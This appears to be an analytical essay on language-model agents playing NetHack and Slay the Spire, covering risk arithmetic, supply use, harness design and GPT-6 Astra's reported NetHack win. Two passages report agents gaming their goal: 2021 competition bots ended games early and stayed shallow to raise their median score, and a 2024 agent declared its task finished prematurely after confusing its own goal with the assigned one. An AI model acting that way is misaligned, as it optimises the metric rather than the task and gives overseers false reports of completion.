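The retreat rule gave a dead character no value, but under BALROG's scoring a dead character keeps its score, so death only takes away the further progress it would have made. For example, a character with a progression of 2% might be able to take a staircase to a level that would raise its score to 3%, with a 30% chance of dying soon after arrival. An agent trying to win should hesitate. An agent trying to maximize progression should go down at once, unless preparing first would give it a good chance of getting much further.

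Models in the original test had little progress to lose by dying. BALROG's *NetHack Learning Environment*, the page that documents the test, reports that GPT-4o averaged 0.37% over five games, with a standard error of 0.37. The two figures can be equal only if one game produced the whole score and the other four scored zero. With results like these, one successful rapid descent raises the average more than any number of long, careful games on the first level.

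The 2021 competition pushed entrants the other way by ranking bots on number of wins, then median game score, then mean score. No bot won a game, so the median decided the order. The median depends on a bot's middling games, so higher scores in its best games would not have improved it. One in twenty of AutoAscend's Valkyries, a strong type of character, scored over 30,000, but raising those scores to 300,000 would have left the bot's median of 5,300 unchanged.

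According to Hambro and colleagues, the teams responded by concentrating on their below-average characters, and some kept weak ones on the top levels, away from dangerous monsters. Some bots also ended a game on reaching a certain score, to avoid running out of time. Stopping early makes sense for an agent judged only on its median score, but it does not help the agent win NetHack. Hambro and colleagues concluded that many teams had pursued points at the expense of progress through the dungeon, and suggested that future contests reward specific achievements instead.

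### Telling bad judgement from indifference

When an agent sends its character downstairs at low health and the character dies, the agent may have misjudged the risk, or it may have judged the risk correctly but pursued a score that does not penalise death. Better information about monsters helps in the first case, but it will not make the agent more cautious in the second.

Researchers could separate them by asking the agent, before each dangerous decision, how likely the character is to die, then comparing its estimates with how often characters do die. If an agent puts the risk at 2% in fights that kill 16% of its characters, its judgement is at fault. Fifty such fights would be enough to show the difference, since about eight characters should die where the agent expected one death. NetHack's wizard mode, a setting for testing the game, lets a person set up the same fight repeatedly,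 and the NetHack Wiki page recommends it for finding the best way out of an emergency.

The next step would be to change only the goal. An agent that correctly puts the risk at 16% and goes ahead when it is scored on progression, but turns back when only a win counts, is responding correctly to how it is scored. If it still goes ahead when only a win counts, and retreating would have set it back only slightly, then it knows the risk but fails to act on it. That would be a different fault, closer to what Google described in Gemini's play.

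By this standard, the shallow play of the 2021 bots came mostly from incentives, because people designed it with the ranking in mind. The rush downstairs in Kenny's experiments could come from underrating the danger or from treating depth as the goal. The late reactions are better evidence of a real weakness, because an agent gains little from retreating late under either goal. A character that leaves a losing fight in time can still go deeper or win.

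## Do agents save, waste or hoard their emergency supplies?

A consumable, such as a healing potion or an escape scroll, helps most when the agent saves it for a danger that would probably kill the character, but it is useless if the character dies still carrying it. Agents have both used items too early and held on to them too long. For language models, though, the evidence of hoarding comes from single runs, not from measurements across many games.

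### One item and three dangers

A small model shows when to use an emergency item and when to save it. The character has one item that cancels one danger, and three dangers remain. Each is 2% lethal with probability 0.7, 10% lethal with probability 0.2, and 40% lethal with probability 0.1. The agent learns how lethal a danger is before deciding whether to use the item on it.

Without the item, the average danger kills the character with probability

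0.7 × 2% + 0.2 × 10% + 0.1 × 40% = 7.4%

so the character survives one danger 92.6% of the time. An agent that never uses the item survives all three with probability 0.926³, or 79.4%. An agent that uses it on the first danger, whatever that is, has two left to face unaided and survives with probability 0.926², or 85.7%.

The best rule can be found by working backwards from the last danger. When only one danger is left, the agent has no reason to save the item, so it uses the item and survives for certain.

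If two dangers remain and the agent uses its item on the first, it must face the second unaided, and its chance of survival is 92.6%. If it keeps the item, it must survive the first danger unaided, but the item will then get it through the second. The agent should therefore use the item if the first danger is a 10% one, since keeping it would give a 90% chance of survival, and keep it if the danger is a 2% one, since that gives 98%. Before the agent knows which danger comes first, its chance of surviving both is 0.7 × 98% + 0.3 × 92.6% = 96.4%.

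With three dangers left, using the item immediately gives the agent an 85.7% chance of survival. Keeping it through a 10% danger gives 0.9 × 96.4% = 86.7%, so the agent should wait, although it should use the item against the same danger when only two are left. Keeping it through a 40% danger gives only 57.8%, so the agent should use it.

| Rule | Chance of surviving all three dangers |
|---|---|
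| Never use the item | 79.4% |
| Use it on the first danger | 85.7% |
| Use it only on a 40% danger | 89.0% |
| Use it on the first danger of 10% or more | 91.2% |
| Best rule | 92.0% |

In general, the agent should use the item if

chance of dying now > 1 − (chance of surviving the later dangers without the item ÷ chance with it)

This threshold is 7.4% with two dangers left and 11.0% with three. It keeps rising as dangers are added but never passes 40%, so in this model an agent facing the worst danger never has a good reason to hold the item back.

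Carrying the item and using it without judging the danger adds 6.3 percentage points to the chance of survival, and choosing the right moment adds another 6.3. An agent that can't tell a 2% danger from a 40% one gets only the first 6.3 points.

Hoarding can do more harm than waste in a single decision. With three dangers left, an agent that keeps its emergency item when facing a 40% risk of death lowers its chance of survival by 28 percentage points, while using the item on a 2% risk lowers it by 9. But 2% risks are seven times as common, so an agent that always wastes the item on them loses more overall.

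A second item also changes the decision. With two items and three dangers, the threshold falls to 3.6%, so the agent should use one on a 10% danger. Its chance of survival rises to 97.5%.

### How soon is it safe to pray again?

Prayer in NetHack is an emergency item that comes back. The game keeps a hidden number, the prayer timeout, which normally falls by one per turn. In the code of version 3.6, the number starts at 300, and how low it must be depends on the character's trouble:

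- In major trouble, prayer can work at 200 or below. Major trouble includes the fatal conditions, hunger at the Weak stage or worse, and low hit points. Hit points count as low at 5 or fewer, or at or below a fraction of the maximum that shrinks as the character gains experience, from one fifth at levels 1 to 5 to one ninth at level 30.
- In minor trouble, such as being merely Hungry, it can work at 100 or below.
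- With no trouble at all, the number must be zero.

A new character in major trouble can pray safely from about turn 100, provided its luck and record of conduct are not negative and its god is not already angry. Praying too soon lowers luck, which can make the next prayer fail.

After a successful prayer, the game sets the timeout to a new random value. It takes 350 and either multiplies or divides it by a random factor, usually between 1 and 2 but occasionally as high as 10. The player never sees the result. The code does, however, imply these chances that enough time has passed:

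| Turns since the last successful prayer | In major trouble | In minor trouble |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 22% | 5% |
| 150 | 50% | 35% |
| 500 | 88% | 77% |
| 1,000 | 95% | 93% |

Players usually wait about 1,000 turns between prayers, which leaves a 5% risk that a prayer made in major trouble comes too soon. AutoAscend waited only 500 turns before praying about hunger, so about one in eight of those prayers would have come too soon.

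Prayer can be used again after a wait, so an agent should use it more freely than a potion. The agent only needs to consider the dangers the character will meet before prayer is safe again, not every danger left in the game. If the character will meet only one, prayer is worth using against a 10% risk of death, however long the game has left. The rules prevent one kind of waste, since a healthy character gets little from praying.

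Prayer also doesn't work in Gehennom, the underworld that forms the lower part of the dungeon, where a winning character badly needs help. The character must cross it on the way down and again on the way up. Once the character has killed the Wizard of Yendor, a powerful enemy who lives there, each successful prayer adds a second random wait, typically around 1,000 turns. An agent that has relied on prayer for 20,000 turns must then change its habits. Just before entering Gehennom, it has little reason to save a prayer, because it can't use one below.

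### Potions, escape items and food

A healing potion leaves a character better off only if it restores hit points faster than the monsters remove them. NetHack's ordinary potion of healing restores 15 hit points on average. Against the monster in the earlier example, which does an average of 3.3 points of damage per round, that lets the character survive four or five more rounds. Against a group that does 20 points per turn, the character ends the turn with fewer hit points than before it drank, and the agent should have used an escape item instead.

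Drinking early is not always a waste either, because a healing potion drunk at full health permanently raises the character's maximum health. An ordinary one adds one point, and a blessed potion of full healing adds eight. A character can also die carrying a healing potion that the agent never identified. This looks like hoarding in the log, but the remedy is to identify items sooner.

Escape items don't work everywhere. A scroll of teleportation moves the character to a random spot on the same level, but some levels block it. A wand of digging starts with four to eight charges and can open a hole beneath the character in a single action, though some floors are too hard to dig through. An agent should be more willing to use an item now if it won't work where the remaining dangers are.

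Unlike these other supplies, food is certain to be needed. A character starts with 900 units of nutrition and normally uses one per turn. A food ration provides 800, so a game of 37,140 turns takes about 45 rations' worth of food beyond the starting supply. Most of that has to come from corpses, which go bad within a few dozen turns, while rations keep. An agent should therefore eat safe corpses first and save the rations.

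Prayer can replace a meal because it resets a Weak character's nutrition to 900. A character that ate nothing and prayed each time it became Weak would pray about every 850 turns. Each prayer would have roughly an 8% chance of coming too soon, so ten in a row would succeed only 44% of the time. The character would also have no prayer to spare when a monster nearly killed it.

Hunger goes from Hungry to Weak in about 100 turns, so an agent that ignores food until these warnings appear, as agents did in Kenny's Glyphbox experiments, may already be too far from its next meal to recover.

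### Slay the Spire

Slay the Spire is a roguelike in which the player fights with cards. The character climbs a tower, fighting along the way and collecting cards, potions and gold. Damage carries over from one fight to the next, so health is also a supply that has to last. A player can win every fight but the last, then lose that one because the earlier fights used up too much health.

Hoarding potions can also waste them, because the character can carry only a few. When the slots are full, the character must use or discard a potion to pick up another. An agent with full slots should therefore use a potion even in a fairly safe fight if it expects to find another soon.

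*How well can AI play Slay the Spire?* (Ou and Chen, 2026) introduced SpireClimb, a test from the research organisation Epoch AI. The best models won more than 90% of runs at the easiest setting and up to 20% at the hardest. Months earlier, leading models could barely beat the game. *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) gives results for individual models and for top human players, including on the 2026 sequel, which the models know less about. The last column gives the total hazard *H* of a run, which is minus the natural logarithm of the win rate.

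| Game and setting | Player | Win rate | Total hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, easiest | GPT-6 Astra | 98% | 0.02 |
| Original, hardest | GPT-6.1 Sol | 20% | 1.6 |
| Original, hardest | GPT-6 Astra | 17% | 1.8 |
| Original, hardest | Top humans | 85% | 0.16 |
| Sequel, hardest | GPT-6 Astra | 35% | 1.05 |
| Sequel, hardest | Top humans | 95% | 0.05 |

At the original's hardest setting, the best models face about ten times the total hazard of top human players. In the sequel, Astra wins more often, but its hazard is about twenty times that of top humans. Bad luck can't explain gaps this large, since top humans draw their cards from the same game.

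Poor use of supplies might partly explain lower win rates at harder settings. In *Slay the Spire 2*, these settings reduce supplies directly, according to Untapped.gg's *Slay the Spire 2 Ascensions Guide*. The game calls its difficulty levels Ascensions, which are unrelated to ascension in NetHack. From level 2, the Ancients, characters who heal the player, restore only 80% of missing health, so a character with 20 of its 80 hit points would go up to 68 instead of 80. Level 3 cuts the gold from enemies and chests by 25%, and level 4 removes a potion slot. But level 1 also makes elites, the stronger enemies, more common. A lower win rate at the hardest setting could come from bad saving, bad fighting or a bad deck, and win rates alone aren't enough to identify the cause.

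### Does written advice help?

*AgenticSTS* (Cheng, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested how memory affects language models in the sequel. A typical run took 67 strategic model calls, plus about 500 smaller decisions handled by simple rules or a faster model. The harness writes a fresh prompt for each decision, with the rules, the current state and selected notes, but no transcript of earlier decisions.

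This design can make it harder for agents to save supplies. A plan to keep a potion for the next boss (the strong enemy that ends each stage of the climb) spans dozens of decisions. The agent still sees the potion in its inventory, but it loses the reason for keeping it unless the harness carries that reason forward in a note. Cheng and colleagues allow for this by keeping a short running summary of strategy for each run.

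At the easiest setting, the agent won 3 of 10 games without stored advice and 6 of 10 with a library of strategic guides on topics such as combat, bosses and route choice. With summaries of past runs added to the guides, it still won 6 of 10. The developers report that people win 16% of games at this setting.

The difference between 3 and 6 wins could easily be chance. Cheng and colleagues give a p-value of about 0.37, and they would need around 42 games with each version to reliably detect a true rise from 30% to 60%. Even a clear improvement would not show that the guides had helped the agent save its supplies, because the guides also cover nearly every other part of the game.

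### Energy that cannot be saved

*Claude Plays Slay the Spire 2* (2026), one person's experiment, provides the clearest case of a language model holding back a resource it needed. Claude Opus 4.6 reached a boss that starts a countdown at 4 and adds six cards to the player's deck. Playing one of these cards raises the countdown by 1 and uses one energy, the limited resource needed to play cards each turn. The game includes a hint that something happens when the countdown reaches zero.

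The model could not predict what would happen, so it observed instead of playing the cards. It then ended its turn to save energy, while noting that energy "doesn't carry over" to the next turn. The countdown reached zero, and the character died in four turns.

Unlike a potion, unused energy in this game disappears at the end of the turn, so a player with a useful card in hand gains nothing by saving it. The model had stated this but still acted as though saving energy were good in itself. It was also running an experiment that could end the run, when it would have been safer to keep the countdown up until it understood how the countdown worked.

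The same model used a potion well in another fight. It made an enemy take 50% more damage, drank a potion that raised its own strength for one turn, and then played a card that attacked twice, so the extra strength counted twice. A different supply problem arose when a weaker model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, wrote notes about relics (items with lasting effects) from its own run. Opus later read the notes and assumed it had those relics too. An agent that makes this mistake will take risks that only the missing item would justify.

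### A trained program that wins while wasting potions

*Amber Eye*, by the developer 8e9f (December 2026), describes a program that won 90 of 100 games of the original Slay the Spire at its highest difficulty, including 19 in a row, playing only the Ironclad character. This result is consistent with a true win rate of about 83% to 94%, which is level with top human players or somewhat above them.

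Amber Eye, which is not a language model, learned by playing about 13.8 million games on a desktop computer over roughly a month, starting with almost no knowledge of the rules. During the 100 games, it examined about 262,000 positions before each move, so it could compare the possible results of drinking a potion with those of keeping it. It had no access to the seed or the state of the random number generator, so it did not know which card would come next.

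The program still sometimes wastes potions. 8e9f also highlights the last of the 100 games, in which the program preserved its resources poorly and made a weak position worse.

The training rewarded progress through the game and remaining health as well as victory. Rewarding only victory gives a beginner almost nothing to learn from, because a program that loses every game gets the same reward whether it dies in the first fight or just short of the end. A reward for progress distinguishes those two games, and a reward for health distinguishes losing 5 hit points in a fight from losing 40, long before the program wins a game.

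These rewards can also train a program to waste potions. If a potion saves 15 hit points in an easy fight, the program gets credit for the health right away. If it keeps the potion, it benefits only if it reaches a harder fight, uses the potion well there and wins. A program that values health slightly too much will drink too early. This may be why Amber Eye wastes potions, though a search that doesn't look far enough ahead would produce the same behaviour.

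Its record shows that an agent that otherwise plays well can misuse some supplies and still survive nine games in ten at the hardest setting. Small timing errors also made little difference in the model with three dangers, where using the item on the first danger of 10% or more did less than one percentage point worse than the best rule.

### Good at recovery, poor at preparation

An agent can also run short of supplies because it never gathered them. In *ASIWorld*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) put 14 language-model agents into a shared survival game in which characters gather food, make equipment and explore dungeons. All 14 used the same harness and played for seven hours.

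The agents usually recovered from problems that the game made visible. Every agent that ran out of food eventually found some and ate. All but one of the agents that lacked materials for an item or had a setback in combat later completed an item or won a fight. But recovery could be very inefficient. One agent tried to build on unsuitable ground 468 times before it found places that worked.

Preparation was much weaker. Twelve of the 14 agents filled at most two of their five equipment slots, so they entered dungeons without full armour, and most got no further than the first or second floor. Claude Opus 5.5 filled all five slots, reached the fifth floor and defeated two bosses. Armour may not explain the difference, because a more capable agent would probably both prepare and fight better. Kimi K3 made a top-tier weapon but never got past the first floor.

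Lin and colleagues ran only one seven-hour season, so luck and each agent's choice of activity affect the results. ASIWorld also has no permanent death. A character that is knocked down can return to the dungeon, and damage it has already done to an enemy can remain. An agent that learns to wear armour after its first defeat does reasonably well there, but in NetHack that defeat would have ended the game.

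The contrast fits the fact that the game gives no error message for an empty armour slot or for a potion that stays in the pack for 10,000 turns. A harness could remind the agent by listing the character's emergency items whenever its hit points fall below half, and by asking before each descent what the character still lacks.

### How to measure hoarding

Even an agent that plays perfectly will sometimes die with an unused item, so counting unused items at death would overstate hoarding. In the three-danger model, an agent following the best rule dies 8.0% of the time, and in 58% of those deaths it still has the item. In those cases it was right to keep the item, but a danger with only a 2% or 10% chance of killing the character did so. Real fights last several turns, which gives a good player more chances to use an item before dying, so the share should be lower in practice, though not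 zero.

A better test would be to take each death with a usable item in the pack, restore the game to the moment when the fight turned bad, and play on many times, using the item in half of the replays and keeping it in the other half. The agent hoarded if using the item raised the chance of winning the whole run by ten percentage points, and was right to wait if using it lowered that chance. Researchers could identify waste the same way, by replaying the moments when an agent did use an item.

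Slay the Spire is a good game to study first because much of the material already exists. Cheng and colleagues have released 298 completed runs with records of the prompts behind the decisions. A strong program such as Amber Eye could estimate the chance of winning with and without a potion, much as chess programs grade human moves. But Amber Eye itself tends to waste potions, which would bias its estimates towards using them early.

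## What did it take for a language model to survive a complete game?

On September 21, 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra won NetHack after 37,140 turns. It played version 3.6.7 on the public server Hardfought, as a dwarven Valkyrie named CodexDelver. As far as Kenny, who ran the experiment, could determine, this was the first recorded win by a language-model agent. Astra won on its third attempt, after coming close on the first and failing again on the second.

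In January, when the models in Kenny's experiments were still rushing downstairs and reacting late, Kenny was convinced that winning would take a carefully handmade harness. Astra ended up writing the harness, and Kenny neither wrote nor read any of the code.

The game ran on Hardfought's server, so Astra could not copy the save file or inspect unexplored parts of the dungeon, and the server made its own record of the win. The record's filename has a September 9 timestamp. Servers usually name these files after the game's start time, so the game probably took about twelve days, or roughly 28 seconds per turn, including any pauses.

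### The harness that Astra built

Astra saw the game through a terminal, as a person would, with some structure added to the text. It sent actions in batches and left the tedious parts of play to helper programs. It kept its memory in files, so it did not depend on one long conversation. It could also consult reference material while playing, including NetHack's source code.

Helper programs reduce the number of decisions in which the model can make a fatal mistake. In the earlier example of a game with 20,000 decisions, an agent had an even chance of surviving if it made one fatal mistake per 28,900 decisions. Suppose that code safely handles 15,000 of those decisions, such as each step along a known route. The model then has the same chance of surviving if it makes one fatal mistake per 7,200 decisions. But a bug in a helper program recurs until the agent notices and fixes it, so a route-finding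 program that ignores traps will ignore them on every walk.

Reading the game's source code is normal among serious players, and Ryan and colleagues call it practically a rite of passage. An agent with the code can look up exactly when prayer becomes safe or which attacks ignore armour, but not where the stairs are in the current dungeon or which potion heals.

Astra acted on its knowledge of the game for 37,140 turns, which was probably more decisive than having access to the rules. Kenny values NetHack as a test because a model can explain resistances or a monster well and then fail to apply that knowledge. GPT-5.2's knowledge already included the danger of throne rooms in January. A good harness makes such knowledge easier to act on by showing the model the relevant fact at the right time.

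### Why a batch of actions has to stop early

Calling the model once per turn would have required 37,140 calls. Batching ten turns per call would cut that to about 3,700, but the model would get no new information until each batch ended. Kenny describes Astra's solution as batching "without blindly holding down a key".

The obvious way to batch actions in a fight is a loop that attacks until the monster is dead or the character has lost half its hit points. This works against a jackal but can be fatal against a cockatrice, because a hiss can start turning the character to stone while its hit points are still high. The loop doesn't check for this, so it keeps attacking during the few turns in which eating a lizard corpse would have saved the character.

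The same loop fails faster against a floating eye. Hitting it once can paralyse the character for a hundred turns, and checking hit points won't prevent that. A loop that rests until the character has healed has a similar flaw, because it checks only hit points, which rise while the character gets hungrier.

The length of the batch determines how often a warning comes too late. Suppose a condition kills *w* turns after its warning appears, each action takes one turn, and the warning is equally likely to follow any action in a batch of *n*. If *n* is greater than *w* and nothing interrupts the batch, then

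share of warnings the model sees too late = (*n* − *w*) / *n*

If a character has five turns to live when the warning appears, a model that sends its actions in batches of ten will see the warning too late half the time, and one that uses batches of thirty will see it too late 83% of the time. With batches of five, the model always has at least one turn left to respond, though one turn may not be enough if it first has to take the cure out of a bag.

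In *How to win really fast*, Luxidream warns that human players who race through NetHack are also likely to miss messages about dangers that could end the run, including stoning, sliming, drowning and fainting. Luxidream advises them to make the game stop whenever such a message appears. A harness can do the same and cancel the remaining actions.

But a list of dangerous messages protects only against dangers somebody anticipated. A more cautious harness would list the harmless messages and stop on everything else. It would sometimes use a model call on an unnecessary stop, but overlooking a dangerous message can end the game.

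Stopping often is also cheaper than it sounds. If each action has probability *s* of triggering a stop, a batch of up to *n* actions runs for an average of

(1 − (1 − *s*)^*n*) / *s* actions

A ten-action batch averages 9.6 actions in a quiet corridor, where 1% of actions trigger a stop, and two in a fight where half of them do. Suppose 30,000 of the 37,140 turns are quiet and the rest are like the fight. The whole game takes about 6,700 calls, less than a fifth of the number needed without batching, and more than half of those calls occur during the 7,140 dangerous turns. The model is therefore called most often where most of the risk is, without anyone having to identify those turns in advance.

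Before Astra, the harness that Jeurissen and colleagues built in 2024 could already interrupt one of its agent's ready-made skills partway through. But when the agent was told to win the game, it sometimes confused a goal of its own with the assigned one and declared the task finished too early, so the researchers removed the command for ending the task.

### Five games in the same dungeon

An agent can learn from its death if its records survive. *PRO-LONG* (Fox, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested how much this helps. Its agents played NetHack in series of five games, all with the same seed. Each game allowed up to 20,000 actions, in batches of at most 30.

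The agents were coding agents, meaning language models that can run programs and read and write files. In one version, the harness also kept a log. After every action, it recorded the agent's plan, the action and the resulting screen. It never summarised or deleted anything, even when a character died. The agent could search the log for a word or write a short program to analyse it. In the comparison version, the agent had no log but could write its own notes.

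| Model | Average best score in five games, no log | With the full log |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 13.5% | 24.5% |
| Kimi K3 | 5.1% | 11.3% |

The scores are BALROG progression, averaged over ten series with GPT-5.6 and fifteen with Kimi K3. The log helped only modestly in the first game of a series, when it held nothing from earlier lives, and most of its advantage came in later games. Kimi's best score in any series was 12.6% until the fourth and fifth games, when it rose to 37.9%.

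An agent's best score can rise but never fall as it plays more games, even if it learns nothing. Suppose an agent has a one-in-five chance of scoring 20% in each game and otherwise scores 2%. It would average 5.6% per game, but its best score over five games would average 14.1%. Both versions got five tries, so the evidence for learning is the gap between them.

It is also weaker evidence about survival than about progress, because an agent can improve its best score by using its knowledge of the dungeon to get deeper before it dies, without playing more safely. The limit of 20,000 actions would also have cut short most winning games, but a typical game ended long before the limit. A series averaged a little over 24,000 actions, or about 4,900 per game.

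### How much history the model should see

The log is also relevant to how much of the past a harness should show the model. Sinha and colleagues' results supported deleting old turns, while Mittal's supported keeping them. Fox and colleagues avoid the choice by separating the text in the model's context from the text it can look up.

They tested this separation in detail on ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games whose rules the agent has to discover. GPT-5.5's harness condensed the accumulated text once it reached a limit, which they lowered from 244,000 tokens (word fragments) to 64,000. With the log, GPT-5.5 scored 44.3% at the smaller limit and 41.2% at the larger, a difference within the margin of error. Without the log, its score dropped steadily as the limit shrank.

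Erasing the agent's own files after every model call lowered the score from 24.0% to 19.9% without the log, but hardly changed it with the log, from 41.2% to 40.7%. An agent with the full log had little need for its own notes. Such a log would be useful in NetHack, where a wrong note about a potion can go unnoticed for thousands of turns, because the agent could still check what happened when the character drank it.

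ARC-AGI-3, however, lets the player reset a level, so searching the log late does little harm. In NetHack, the agent has to check when it last prayed before it prays again, and even with a complete log it will do that only if it suspects that the answer matters. A harness would do better to show the agent, at every call, the few facts it could die from overlooking.

### What a death teaches about the next dungeon

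In an ordinary game, with a new dungeon, some of what an agent learned on a fixed seed would be useless or worse.

| Learned in an earlier game | Same seed | New dungeon |
|---|---|---|
| Never hit a floating eye in melee | Useful | Useful |
| A fix for a bug in the batching code | Useful | Useful |
| Where the first level's stairs are | Useful | Useless |
| Which colour of potion heals | Useful | Misleading |

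The last row describes the dangerous case, because an agent that trusts a note about potions from an earlier dungeon may drink the wrong one when it is nearly dead. Its records should mark which facts apply to only one dungeon.

A fixed seed may not reproduce the whole dungeon. Standard NetHack creates each level when the character first arrives there, using the same sequence of random numbers that it uses for fights. One different move on the first level can therefore change the levels below, unless the researchers' version of the game fixes them separately. The first level, the starting equipment and the effects of each potion colour stay the same because the game sets them before the player's first move.

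An invented example shows how much these kinds of knowledge could help. Suppose an agent's total hazard over a game is 3, which gives it a 5% chance of winning. Of that hazard, 1.2 comes from ignorance of general rules, 0.8 from not knowing this dungeon, and 1.0 from bad luck and careless play. If the agent has learned all the general rules from earlier deaths, its chance in a new dungeon rises to about 17%. On the same seed, it could in principle also know the dungeon, which would raise its chance to 37%. More deaths would not reduce the remaining hazard of 1.0 unless the agent also became more careful.

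A death also gives information only about the part of the game the character reached. An agent that dies five times on the fifth level may become very good at the first five levels and still have no experience of Medusa. In this respect Astra's near miss was far more useful than an early death, because it exposed the harness to nearly everything a winning game requires.

Fox and colleagues' results don't show how much of the improvement came from general lessons. A sixth game in which the agent kept its log but got a new seed would help, because any advantage over the version without a log would have to come from knowledge that transfers. Astra's win is some evidence that such knowledge can be enough, because a public server gives each new character a new dungeon, so a map from the first two attempts would have been no use in the third.

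### What one win in three attempts can establish

Taken at face value, one win in three means a win rate of 33%, or about one death per 34,000 turns. The uncertainty around that figure is enormous. If the true win rate is *p* and the games are independent, then

chance of at least one win in three games = 1 − (1 − *p*)³

This chance is only 2.5% when *p* is about 0.8%, so lower values are hard to believe. An agent with a true win rate of 91% would win one game or none only 2.5% of the time. The usual 95% interval therefore runs from about 1% to 91%. That range corresponds to anything from one death per 7,800 turns, slightly better than the average on public servers, to one per 375,000, better than the expert marvin.

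The upper limit assumes that Kenny decided beforehand to play three games. If the plan was to play until Astra won, the upper limit is based on the chance of two losses in a row and drops to 84%. The lower limit stays the same.

The attempts were not independent either. Astra built the harness, and files remain after a character dies, so code and notes could pass from one game to the next. If these improved, each attempt tested a slightly different agent, and the last was probably the best. Future attempts with the finished harness might then win more often than one time in three. But the third attempt may instead have succeeded because its dungeon was easier.

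The length of the games is slightly more informative than the number of wins. If both failures ended in death, Astra died twice in more than 37,140 turns, or less than once per 18,600 turns. The near miss presumably added many thousands more turns. Still, an estimate based on two deaths could easily be wrong by a factor of three.

### Why did the same model score 20.61% elsewhere?

GPT-6 Astra has also played NetHack under BALROG's plain harness, which gives the model no tools, so it cannot write a helper program, search a log or keep a file. Its best published game there reached 20.61% progression, according to Fox and colleagues.

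| Agent | Games played | Best progression |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 in Glyphbox, Kenny's January harness | 37 | 12.56% |
| GPT-6 Astra in BALROG's harness | 5 | 20.61% |
| GPT-5.6 with a full log, first games only | 10 | 25.66% |
| GPT-5.6 with a full log, all games | 10 series of up to five | 40.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra in its own harness | 3 | 100% (won) |

The table suggests that the model and the harness both matter. Astra's best score in five games with a sparse harness was higher than GPT-5.2's best in 37 games with software made for NetHack. GPT-5.6 with tools and a log beat Astra's sparse-harness score in a first game, when it had no earlier games to learn from. These are best scores from different numbers of games, so small differences mean little.

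The same model's results on ARC-AGI-3 also depend heavily on the harness. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a score of 62.7% with a harness that lets the model carry forward notes it chooses to keep. The model scored 99.9% with a harness that also preserves its internal reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations, and that run cost $19,000 instead of $26,000. So a score of 20.61% in one harness is no reason to doubt a complete win in another.

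Five games under BALROG's harness are too few to rule out that Astra could win there too. An agent that wins a third of its games would win none of five 13% of the time, so the results don't prove that the harness made the difference.

### Luck and an easy character

Ryan and colleagues describe every earlier win by a program, including Astra's, as a narrow escape that relied on lucky seeds and "beginner-friendly" roles. They say that nobody had built a system that could win quickly and reliably with any character. They were introducing their own system, a search that can rewind the game, so they had a reason to stress the contrast, but their objection still deserves an answer.

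The Valkyrie is a strong starting character. NetHackWiki's *Valkyrie* describes a fighter with cold resistance, natural stealth and a good starting sword, and Luxidream says that dwarven Valkyries have "virtually unequaled starting stats". Many inhabitants of the Gnomish Mines are also peaceful towards dwarves. Most of the bots in the 2021 competition did best with Valkyries. A win with a Valkyrie is no evidence that Astra could get a Tourist, who starts out weak and badly armed, through the first thousand turns.

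But an easy character had never been enough. The 2021 bots played thousands of games as Valkyries without a win, and Jeurissen and colleagues had their agent play only Valkyries. Good starting equipment also helps most early in the game. By the time a character has crossed Gehennom to reach the Amulet and crossed it again to carry the Amulet out, it survives mostly on equipment and resistances the player had to find.

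Luck is harder to judge. An agent with the public's win rate of 0.45% would have only a 1.3% chance of winning at least one of three games. Even if playing a Valkyrie made a win ten times as likely, the chance would be only 13%. Astra's first attempt also came close to winning in a different dungeon, which would be a strange coincidence if the agent needed an unusually favorable dungeon to get far. Long human winning streaks suggest that an expert can win about nine dungeons in ten, so winnable dungeons are common.

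Nobody knows how many other people were trying, which weakens this reply. A first win gets written up, but many failures may go unreported. If fifty people had each run three games with an agent no better than the public average, there would have been about a 50% chance that at least one of them saw a win. Kenny's account covers all three of Astra's games, so it rules out hidden failures in this experiment but not in others. The near miss is the best evidence that the win wasn't only a result of selection, since a lucky winner from a large group would usually have died early in both games before its win.

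Ryan and colleagues' objection about reliability stands, because one ascension shows that a language-model agent can survive a complete game, but not that it usually would. To find out, somebody would have to fix the number of games in advance, freeze the harness and notes, assign characters at random from NetHack's thirteen roles, and publish every death. Ten wins in thirty games would narrow the plausible win rate to between 17% and 53%. If each game took twelve days, playing all thirty one after another would take about a year.

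## What happens when death can be undone?

The number of turns it takes to win a long game, including failed attempts, grows in proportion to the game's length if a player can return to a saved position after each death, but exponentially if every death sends the player back to the first turn.

### The arithmetic of a checkpoint

If a game has 20 stages and the player passes each stage 80% of the time, the probability of passing all 20 in a row, as permadeath requires, is 0.8^20, or about 1.15%. A player who restarts after every death therefore needs about 87 runs on average to win. A player who resumes at the stage that killed the character has to pass each stage only once, which takes an average of 1 ÷ 0.8 = 1.25 tries per stage, or 25 stage attempts in all.

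The 87 attempts are whole games, though most of them end within the first few stages. To compare the two players in the same unit, write *p* for the chance of passing a stage and *n* for the number of stages. The average number of stage attempts is then

restarting from the beginning: (1/*p*^*n* − 1) / (1 − *p*)

resuming at the last stage reached: *n* / *p*

| Stages | Whole games needed, restarting | Stage attempts, restarting | Stage attempts, resuming |
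|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 42 | 12.5 |
| 20 | 87 | 429 | 25 |
| 40 | 7,523 | 37,600 | 50 |
| 80 | 57 million | 283 million | 100 |

Each extra stage multiplies the number of games needed by the player who restarts by 1.25, because it ends a fifth of the runs that would otherwise have won. For the player who resumes, it adds 1.25 attempts and doesn't change the number needed for the earlier stages.

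The same calculation works for NetHack turns. Suppose a character dies at a constant average rate of once every 5,400 turns, the rate implied by the median human game, and a win takes 37,140 turns. A player who restarts after every death would need about 5.2 million turns to win once. With a checkpoint every 1,000 turns, the total falls to about 41,000, only 10% more than a game without deaths. With a checkpoint every 10,000 turns, it would be about 102,000.

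Checkpoints help less when one stage is much harder than the rest. Suppose the player passes 19 of the 20 stages 95% of the time and the other one only 3% of the time. The overall win rate is still about 1.1%, but the player who resumes from checkpoints now needs 53 stage attempts, 33 of them at the hard stage. If the player doesn't know how to pass that stage, adding checkpoints won't produce a win.

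A checkpoint also preserves any mistake made before it. If each of the 19 saves between stages has a 5% chance of recording a dead end, a player who keeps only the latest save has a 62% chance of getting permanently stuck. A NetHack character barred from the Quest on turn 8,000 would still be barred after reloading a save from turn 9,000. To escape, the player needs an older save and a way to work out how far back to go.

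### How Antithesis searches NetHack

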